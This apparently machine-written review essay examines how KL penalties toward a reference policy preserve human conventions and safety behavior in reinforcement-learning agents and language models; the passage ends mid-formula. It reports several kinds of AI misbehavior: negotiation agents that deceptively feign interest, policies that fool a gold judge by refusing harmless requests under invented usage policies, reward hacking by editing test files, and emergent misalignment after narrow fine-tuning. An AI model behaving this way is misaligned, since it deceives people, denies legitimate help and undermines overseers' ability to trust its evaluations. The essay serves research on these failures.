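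The experiments also help separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting weights, which the early summarization work could not do. An agent called DNVI began self-play from networks that imitated people, but had no penalty for diverging from them. Its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on, and it scored 15% in a mixed population of AI agents, compared with 28% to 29% for Diplodocus and 13% for DORA. Starting from human play therefore did not preserve human conventions for long, although the comparison is imperfect because DNVI's training also used a different algorithm to find equilibria.

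BRBot's result suggests that part of the benefit comes from knowing how people play, whether or not the agent has to play that way itself. BRBot trained against opponents that behaved like people, so it learned to adapt to them from the reward alone. Diplodocus also has almost no penalty on its own choices. At λ = 0.0001, an advantage of 0.0007 in estimated score is enough to offset the penalty on an action to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in 1,000. Its human-like play must come more from the candidate moves and value estimates it learned among human-like players than from the penalty.

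### Driving among people

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to simulated traffic in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained driving policies by self-play with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward had no terms for yielding, keeping a distance or driving at a normal speed. For most policies, they added a forward KL penalty toward a small network that imitated human drivers. They then tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes where all other road users followed recorded human paths.

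| Human driving behind the reference | Reached the goal safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no penalty | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

A KL penalty toward a reference policy trained on half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. Policies trained with the penalty left larger gaps, yielded at intersections and took an average of 64 time steps to finish, compared with 38 without it. Their at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2.0% involving a change in velocity above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without the penalty.

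On its own, the reference policy, the 30-minute imitation network, reached its goal safely in only 37% of these scenes. Reinforcement learning with the penalty corrected most of its failures and kept much of its driving style, although the policy left the road about twice as often. Without the penalty, the policy diverged further from the reference throughout training. The two kinds of policy completed the task about equally well, so a developer who tracked only task completion would have missed this divergence.

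Recorded drivers can't react to the policy, which seriously limits these tests. Among policies trained on the largest set of maps, at-fault collision rates in the 200 most interactive scenes were 2.1% to 3.0% with the penalty and 4.9% without it. Cornelisse and colleagues don't establish how well the results would transfer to real roads.

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a reverse KL penalty to keep a policy close to a larger model trained on human traffic. Their experiments separate the penalty's entropy part from its log-probability part. They measured realism with a composite score that compares simulated speeds, interactions and road use with recordings. A policy with only the task reward scored 0.70. Adding a reward for actions with high probability under the reference gave 0.69, while adding the full KL penalty to a goal reward gave 0.73. The log-probability reward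 alone made driving less varied, so the entropy part seems to matter for reproducing the range of human behavior. In a version for pedestrians and cyclists, removing the KL term lowered the score from 0.729 to 0.607.

The realism score can penalize good driving. Chang and colleagues describe a recorded driver who turned into a parking lot. Their policy lost points for going straight and staying on the road.

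Another driving project, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), penalizes the forward divergence from a policy trained in a different city, to keep driving human-like and limit reward hacking while the new policy adapts to local roads. Penalties in both directions have thus worked in traffic, and Jacob and colleagues used one direction for chess and the other for Diplomacy without finding the choice critical. The direction matters less in driving than for a prohibition, because the reference policy yields and keeps its distance all the time.

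### Negotiators that learned to bluff

An older experiment, closer to language models, shows a norm failing. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 written negotiations between people. Two participants had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each knew only their own values for the items. A small recurrent network first learned to imitate these conversations and then practiced negotiating for points.

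When both negotiators learned from the reward during training, their messages drifted away from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one negotiator as a fixed model that imitated people, and made one supervised update on human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates. The supervised updates served the same purpose as a KL penalty, but used the human data directly instead of a reference policy.

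Training largely preserved the agents' language. Their perplexity on human messages, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, an increase of about 0.07 nats per token in loss. Most of the new sentences in their messages were fluent English.

The models did not preserve honesty as well. The people in the data had generally been honest, but the researchers found many cases in which their models pretended to want a worthless item so that they could later concede it. They did not count how often this happened or compare the rate with the imitation model's. The example they printed comes from an agent that also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

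The reward-trained agents also bargained in ways people disliked. They kept repeating the same demand, and the planning version sometimes said "I agree" before making a counteroffer. Scores are out of 10, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Agent | Reached a deal with a person | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
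| Reinforcement learning and planning | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 5.4 to 7.1 against the frozen imitation model. It brought no gain against people, because they often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent. The imitation model had learned how people talk in negotiations, but was much less likely than they were to walk away.

### Conventions that pay and rules that cost

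A convention such as driving on the right is worth following because other people follow it. Suppose that people keep right 95% of the time, and that a driver earns 1 for choosing the same side as an oncoming car and 0 otherwise. Keeping right then earns 0.95 on average and keeping left 0.05. With a reference that also keeps right 95% of the time, the optimal odds at β = 0.1 are

(0.95/0.05) × exp(0.9/0.1) ≈ 154,000 to 1 in favor of keeping right

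Reward and penalty favor the same choice. Suppose instead that the same reference policy's 95% choice is to follow a moral rule, and that breaking the rule earns 0.9 more. With β unchanged, the exponent changes sign, and the optimal policy follows the rule about 0.2% of the time.

Most of the successes in games resemble the driver's case. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among the recorded human drivers instead of by self-play, and these policies caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes. Like BRBot's result, this suggests that policies can learn a convention from an accurate reward when they train with human partners or good imitations of them. Self-play lacks those partners, and the penalty supplies some of the information they would have provided.

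Unhurried driving is a partial exception because it lowers reward. Each time step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1%, so the goal is worth about 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. The penalty preserved a human pace even though driving that slowly reduced the goal's value by nearly a quarter. Slower driving also avoids some collisions, which recovers part of the loss. The result is evidence that a penalty can sustain a habit against a moderate incentive, as the formula predicts. The habit in this case is an average speed, which can change gradually.

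Whether following a norm increases reward also depends on who is in the training environment. Honest and flexible bargaining had some value among real people, who could refuse a deal, but much less against a frozen partner that usually accepted one. A language model's reward can have the same defect. Human raters may mark down a reply in the wrong language, but a program that checks only the final answer no longer rewards the convention of answering in the user's language. And when a model edits a test file to pass, no other player can object or retaliate.

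The game experiments therefore support using a KL penalty for conventions that the reward favors or ignores. They are weak evidence about refusals, honesty under pressure or other rules that reduce reward. Their measurements would also miss most violations of such rules. A policy could match 54% of human chess moves, or the average speed of human traffic, and still do something in one of every 10,000 decisions that no person would do. Diplomacy also lacks a prohibition to test, because the people whose games the agents imitated betray their allies as an ordinary part of play.

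## Whether distance from the reference predicts what a language model loses

Most requests to a language model lack the archive of human responses that chess positions have, so researchers measure how far training has moved a model from its reference and test whether that distance predicts what the model has lost. The distance often predicts the loss of skills, at least among models that learned the same new task, but it is less reliable across tasks and training methods. Reinforcement learning preserves most skills even without a KL penalty, apparently because the model learns from responses it already produces. Very few of these studies measure whether a model still follows a rule.

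### The rise and fall of true reward

A policy's reward can rise because its responses are improving or because it is exploiting errors in the reward model. To separate the two, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

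The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy reward went on rising. If d is the square root of KL(policy‖initial policy), the gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold reward peaks at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, and is back to its starting value at about 148 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks came later. A larger policy made little difference, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

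Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold reward followed a similar curve, d × (a − b × d), but rose and then fell at much smaller KL divergences than it did under reinforcement learning. KL distance is therefore useful for tracking optimization within one method but poor for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues also point out that a very small, targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behavior with only a small increase in KL divergence, as the calculations for rare acts showed.

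### What an explicit penalty added

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold reward at a given distance stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, so they called its effect "akin to early stopping". Judged by gold reward, a developer could stop an unpenalized run at 10 nats and get responses as good as those from a penalized run that settled at the same distance.

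At the same distance from the reference, penalized policies earned more proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no more gold reward, so the two must have differed in ways that raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. A single quality score therefore can't show which policy kept more of the reference's habits.

Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which discourages each update from moving far from a recent copy of the policy and so indirectly slows the drift from the initial policy. This seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

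Later work has broadly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference comparisons without training a separate reward model. The evidence on the penalty is more mixed. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gradually lowering β gave notably better results than keeping it fixed, and periodically replacing the reference worked even better, so the form of the penalty can matter.

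Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the two-judge design with newer models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge, and smaller models trained on its scores supplied the reward. They left out the KL penalty because they observed no improvement from it. When the smaller judges scored directly, the policies showed the familiar rise and fall in gold-judge score.

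Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned very high gold scores, but they had learned to deceive the gold judge. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and added an assessment approving the refusal. The gold judge scored these responses as an improvement even though the policies had lost the ordinary norm of answering a harmless request.

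A 2026 theorem explains why extra distance eventually stops helping. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a policy has a KL budget of K nats and its developer has M preference comparisons, the average gain in gold reward is at most

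σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Even with p = 1, 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 comparisons at most 5.2σ. The data-based limit takes over at about 7 nats in the first case and 13 in the second. Beyond that point, a larger budget can't raise the ceiling and adds a risk of exploiting the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold reward grew very slowly with the amount of training data, M, approximately as the theorem predicts. They selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training policies, but the result still suggests that a fixed KL budget, such as 10 nats, can suit one reward model and be too large for another trained on little data.

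### Forgetting during fine-tuning

These experiments measured how well a policy did at the task it was being trained on. A norm that does not affect the reward is more like a skill left out of training, which the model may therefore lose. Machine-learning researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, general knowledge,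 truthfulness, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers, which it could already do before the training.

Models could learn the new tasks well with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left scores on old tasks nearly unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most of all after training on mathematics. In a further test on chemistry, supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters could all reach high accuracy only by losing old skills.

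Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier to study what predicts forgetting, because they needed far more training runs than would have been practical with language models. They first trained it to recognize clothing and to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so a picture of a 4 could correctly be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many labelings were therefore equally correct, just as many texts can be equally good answers. The researchers then trained the classifier only on the digits and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

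The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

| Change between the original and trained classifier | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(original‖trained), on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(trained‖original), on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

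The R² of 0.96 applies to this small classifier. For the language models, a quadratic fit gave 0.71, which is still a strong relation.

Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends more on the outputs a model is trained toward than on the training method. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which fully correct labeling was closest to the original classifier's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, a classifier given supervised training on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning matched that classifier on both the new task and the old one.

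### A less regular relation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but found distance to be a weaker predictor of it. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning and compared it with two kinds of SFT, training Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They measured the average drop in performance on tasks outside the training. Ordinary SFT used answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. "Self-SFT" used correct answers that the model being trained had written beforehand.

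Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic puzzles with SFT raised its accuracy on them by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4 points. Training it with GRPO raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points and slightly raised its average on the other tasks.

For the two smallest models, Chen and colleagues also estimated the forward divergence on the new task. Each cell below gives the divergence, followed by the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

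| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

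Across these 18 models, the correlation between divergence and loss is 0.52. This corresponds to an R² of 0.27, so a straight line accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in loss. One model lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0, while another lost none at a divergence of 70.6.

The pooled correlation is weak partly because the tasks' divergences differ enormously in scale. Within individual tasks, the correlation is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. But each of these correlations rests on only six models and mostly reflects the gap between GRPO and the two supervised methods, SFT and self-SFT. In four of the six comparisons between SFT and self-SFT, the model that moved further from the reference forgot less, so distance did not reliably rank the supervised models.

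*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergences were correlated with more forgetting after training on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction following after training on another. Each correlation is based on only six measurements.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which train a model by testing many small random changes to its weights. Divergence and forgetting rose together under evolution strategies but showed no association under GRPO. The GRPO runs included a KL penalty, which probably kept the models too close together for divergence to explain much of the forgetting.

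### Why reinforcement learning stays close without a penalty

The penalty itself appears to do little to preserve skills. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with β = 0.05 and β = 0 and found a similar balance between learning and forgetting in every case except the Llama models trained on instruction following. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that removing the penalty from two methods for training models on images made little difference.

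Both groups credit on-policy data, meaning responses the current policy has just generated. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains on text from another source. Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning by making wrong answers less likely, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two features separately on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Learns from its own current responses | Learns from wrong answers |
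|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No |
| SimPO | No | Yes |
| SFT | No | No |

Models trained with 1–0 Reinforce, which only makes the policy's own correct answers more likely, forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO. Models trained with SimPO, which learns from pairs of right and wrong answers written by other models, forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, also reached the same accuracy as SimPO and SFT at much smaller divergences.

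Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem correctly in French 36% of the time, correctly in English 4% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples these answers and strengthens the correct ones in proportion to how often they appear. In the ideal case, the trained model answers correctly in French 90% of the time and in English 10% of the time, the same ratio as before. Its reverse KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.40), or 0.92 nats, and no policy that always answers correctly has a smaller one. Supervised training on English solutions could produce a policy that always answers correctly in English, but its divergence would be ln(1/0.04), or 3.2 nats.

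Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, policy-gradient reinforcement learning converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting model. The proof requires a family of policies with a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack, so they offer it as an explanation of a tendency, not a guarantee for real models.

With rewards of 0 and 1 and a small β, the closed-form optimum for penalized training is almost the same policy, because it also preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers. Training with or without the penalty therefore leads toward nearly the same policy, which may help explain why setting β to 0 changed so little. The match is only approximate because GRPO rescales its rewards.

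Self-SFT caused severe forgetting, which seems to contradict this account. It trains on the starting model's own correct answers, so it imitates the always-correct distribution nearest to the starting model. But the measured divergences suggest that the trained models did not end up near that distribution. Repeated training on a limited set of examples can push a model well past the distribution they came from.

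Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT method generates new examples at the start of each pass through the data. Models trained this way did at least as well on the new task as those trained with ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting.

On-policy training is less able to prevent forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does. Chen and colleagues simulated the case described earlier, in which a policy has separate clusters for old and new behavior. Reinforcement learning left the old cluster nearly intact, while the supervised objective reduced the overlap with old behavior by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the target moved further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. When the policy started with only one cluster, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training did.

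This restraint also offers no protection when a model must break a rule to earn the reward. If a model succeeds only when it edits the test file, then of all the policies that always succeed, the one closest to the reference edits the file every time.

### From lost skills to broken rules

RLHF penalizes the reverse divergence, but the forgetting studies measure a different quantity. The main predictor in *RL's Razor* is the forward divergence on the new task. In the digit experiment, both divergences predicted forgetting almost equally well, but the forward divergence barely depends on how rarely the reference model broke a rule. If violations rise to one in 100, the forward divergence is about 0.010 nats whether they started at one in a million or one in 10,000, while the reverse divergence is more than twice as large if they started at one in a million.

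The choice of prompts also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues measured distance on the new task because no one can list everything a large model could already do. But a mathematics problem gives a model little opportunity to break a norm such as a rule about private information. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) instead measures the forward divergence on the old tasks whose retention it studies. The same approach would work for a particular norm, since a developer can write prompts to which that norm applies.

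Benchmark averages can also hide the loss of a norm. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among the tasks they did not train on, but the table gives losses averaged over five such tasks, so a ten-point drop on one safety dataset would lower the average score by only two points.

To learn whether distance predicts broken rules, researchers would have to count violations on prompts where the rule applies, before and after training, at several values of β. They would also have to separate cases where breaking the rule earns extra reward from those where it doesn't, because the optimal policy treats the two differently. Testing a rule-like disposition would require very large samples, since showing with 95% confidence that a model breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 responses takes about 30,000 responses without a violation.

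In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test. They used GRPO to train five models for safety: four Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and one Mistral model. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, without a KL penalty and with settings that ranged from mild to aggressive. Safety scores fell as the models diverged further from their safety-trained versions, though larger models lost less. Helpfulness also fell, and nearly collapsed at a divergence of around 0.3 nats per token.

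This is evidence that the relation between distance and loss extends to safety behavior. But the models had learned that behavior from a reward, not by imitation, and the study reports average scores, which can stay high while serious violations become more common. The study also had no penalized runs for comparison, so it can't show how much a penalty would have helped.

Sabbaghi and colleagues then changed the original safety training to maximize the reward of the worst policy within a given KL distance of the model. In practice, this gives extra weight to the model's lowest-scoring responses. Models trained this way lost substantially less safety in later fine-tuning. The damage from a given divergence therefore depends partly on how the model originally learned the behavior.

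## Refusals and broader misbehavior after further training

Researchers measure refusal of harmful requests more often than any other rule-like disposition. Reasoning RL mostly leaves refusals in place, but the experiments do not show that the KL penalty is the reason. In supervised fine-tuning, a KL term prevents most of the broad misbehavior that narrow training can cause, but it also blocks some of the intended learning. The term preserves harmful habits as readily as good ones, so some safety training methods apply it only to harmless prompts.

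### A bound on safety drift

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analyze what reasoning RL with a KL penalty does to safety. They treat a model as first choosing a path, meaning a general pattern of tokens, and then writing a response that follows it. Each path r has a fixed probability of solving the task, g(r), and a fixed probability of being safe, s(r). The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales. The average safety of the policy then changes by

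covariance of s and w / average of w

where both quantities are calculated under the reference policy. The size of this ratio is the bound on safety drift.

If safety and success are statistically independent under the reference policy, the covariance is zero and training does not change the safety rate. This holds for every β above zero, so the guarantee depends on the independence assumption and does not require a strong penalty.

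For prompts where the assumption fails, Cho and colleagues prove that the drift is at most the square root of the χ² divergence, which is the average under the reference of (optimal probability/reference probability − 1)². Safety is a probability, so a limit of 1 or more rules nothing out. Suppose each path either always succeeds or always fails, and β is very small. The optimum is then close to the reference restricted to successful paths, and the χ² divergence is 1/p − 1, where p is the reference's success rate. The limit is therefore √(1/p − 1), which is below 1 only on prompts that the reference solves more than half the time. On a prompt that it solves 20% of the time, the limit is 2.

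Under the exact formula, safety can fall when breaking a rule earns reward. Suppose the reference passes a set of tests honestly in one response in 100, passes by editing the test file in one response in 1,000, and otherwise fails without touching the file. If only the edits count as unsafe, the reference is safe 99.9% of the time. At a very small β, nearly all the optimal policy's responses pass, and one in 11 of those edits the file, so its safety rate is 9 points lower, at 90.9%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly designed reward can violate independence, but none of their training tasks rewarded unsafe conduct.

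The theorem also covers only prompts that appear in training. A set of mathematics problems contains no requests for help with a crime, so the theorem does not establish whether a model trained on it will still refuse them. That depends on how changes learned from mathematics carry over to other prompts.

### What the refusal tests measured

Cho and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the models they started from. Six had gone through reasoning RL on mathematics or code, and two through supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. They tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, covering subjects such as hate speech and physical danger, and used a classifier to judge whether each response was harmful. The rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after reasoning RL and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

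The results differ by starting model, which the average does not show. The table gives the rate of harmful responses on the largest dataset, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
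| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement came from the two models that were trained from a mathematics model, which rarely refused to begin with. The other four became slightly or moderately more harmful. The 32B model's rate of harmful responses rose by 5.8 points, nearly four standard errors, although its rates on the four smaller datasets changed by 2.5 points or less. Even the least harmful starting model gave a harmful response to one prompt in ten, so the tests measure an ordinary tendency to refuse rather than a rule with almost no exceptions.

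The ablations varied the training algorithm, model size, task, sampling temperature and prompt template, but never β, so they do not isolate the effect of the KL penalty. Cho and colleagues trained their own models with a β of about 0.0001 at 7B and 0.001 at 32B. At these values, the break-even advantage for an act with a reference probability of one in a million is only 0.0014 and 0.014, respectively, so the penalty could not have protected refusals against even a small reward for complying.

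The models trained by supervised fine-tuning differed from the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning in data as well as method, and they also learned far more. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, their accuracy rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%, while the 32B model reached 16.7%. The 32B model's refusals may have survived partly because training changed it so little. Learning from its own responses may also have helped, since on-policy training preserved unrelated skills without any KL penalty.

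### Narrow training that causes broad misbehavior

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including racist views and suggestions of self-harm. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a hard case for preserving norms because training on examples that break one norm leads the model to break many others.

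Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL term prevents it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, using 5,400 examples of each kind. Training minimized

imitation loss + λ × KL divergence between the trained and original models

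The original model had already received safety training. Because the further training was supervised fine-tuning, the researchers calculated the divergence on the text of the examples, whereas reinforcement learning calculates it on responses sampled from the policy.

They then asked eight open-ended questions on subjects outside the training data, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but had a very low alignment score. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7B model at λ = 0.1.

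| Training data | Unrelated questions, no KL | Unrelated questions, with KL | Trained subject, no KL | Trained subject, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The KL term cut broad misalignment by 90–92%. In the 32B model, it lowered the rate from 35–41% to 3–6% for the three kinds of advice, and from 4% to zero for code.

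None of the test questions appeared in training, so a penalty calculated on one set of prompts can protect conduct on others. But the penalized models still gave misaligned answers roughly 5 to 28 times as often as the original 7B model, which did so 0.08% of the time. This result would satisfy a developer who wants to lower the average rate, but not one who needs a rule with almost no exceptions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

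### What the KL term did to the intended learning

The last two columns of the table show that the KL term also weakens learning of the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues used bad medical advice as a stand-in for a task a customer might want a model to learn. At λ = 0.1, the KL term removed between about a third and three-fifths of this narrow behavior. Varying λ for the 7B model trained on medical advice shows the full tradeoff between learning the narrow task and limiting broader misbehavior.

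| λ | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Misaligned on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

A weak KL term halved the broad misbehavior without hurting performance on the narrow task, but a term strong enough to eliminate it also prevented most of the learning. The tradeoff was milder for code, where λ = 0.03 reduced broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% while the rate on coding questions only fell from 51.6% to 50.2%.

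The researchers also trained on harmless tasks. One was algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the KL term, accuracy was at most 1%, no better than before training. On the version with normal operators, the KL term raised accuracy from 37% to 48%.

On a more realistic task, however, the KL penalty did not block new learning. The original model answered none of the questions in a test of Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. The results may differ because the altered algebra contradicts what the original model confidently predicts, while Faroese mostly fills a gap in its knowledge.

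The only reinforcement learning experiment trained a 3B model on school mathematics, and a KL penalty with β = 0.1 lowered its final accuracy from 91% to 88%. The researchers note that emergent misalignment can also arise during reinforcement learning, but they did not measure misalignment in this experiment, so they did not test how well a KL penalty prevents it in that setting.

Adding well-chosen examples to the training data was often a better defense than the KL term. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% extra instruction data, choosing harmless examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. In the 7B model, this kept broad misalignment between 0.3% and 1.5% and left the narrow behavior intact. In the 32B model, the KL term reduced broad misalignment more on three of the four datasets, but it also interfered more with narrow learning.

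### Protection that ends with the penalty

A KL term restrains only the training that includes it. According to Kaczér and colleagues, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2026) found that a KL penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but that a small amount of further training without the penalty brought it back.

Soligo and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment occurs because general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment on one subject. It takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. This would explain why the model relapses when training continues without the penalty, which had been holding it at a solution that training does not otherwise favor.

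Both sets of results come from supervised fine-tuning, where the examples push the model toward misbehavior whether or not it would have produced such text itself. Reinforcement learning can reward a behavior only after the model produces it, so the relapse might be slower there, or might not occur at all if the reward doesn't depend on whether the model follows the norm. With either method, a developer can apply a penalty throughout its own training, but a customer who later fine-tunes the model without one may undo the protection.

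### When the reference is the less safe model

So far the reference has been the safer model, but developers often start with a less safe one, because training for reasoning can weaken refusals. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 57% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. If a developer trains such a model to refuse and uses its starting version as the reference, the KL penalty makes the refusals harder to learn.

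If the starting model refuses a certain request only 1% of the time, refusing becomes as likely as complying once it earns about 4.6β more reward. KL regularization gives a model that complies 1% of the time the same protection against learning to comply. A result proved in *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) implies that, if refusals are the only safe responses, a policy that always responds safely must diverge from a reference that refuses 1% of the time by at least ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

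GRPO adds another difficulty, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, analyze. If the model responds safely 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no safe one, and the reward then gives no direction, much as in abstention collapse. Only the regularizers remain. With weights k on the KL penalty and h on an entropy bonus, and only unsafe responses within reach, the optimum is

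policy(y) ∝ reference(y)^(k/(k + h))

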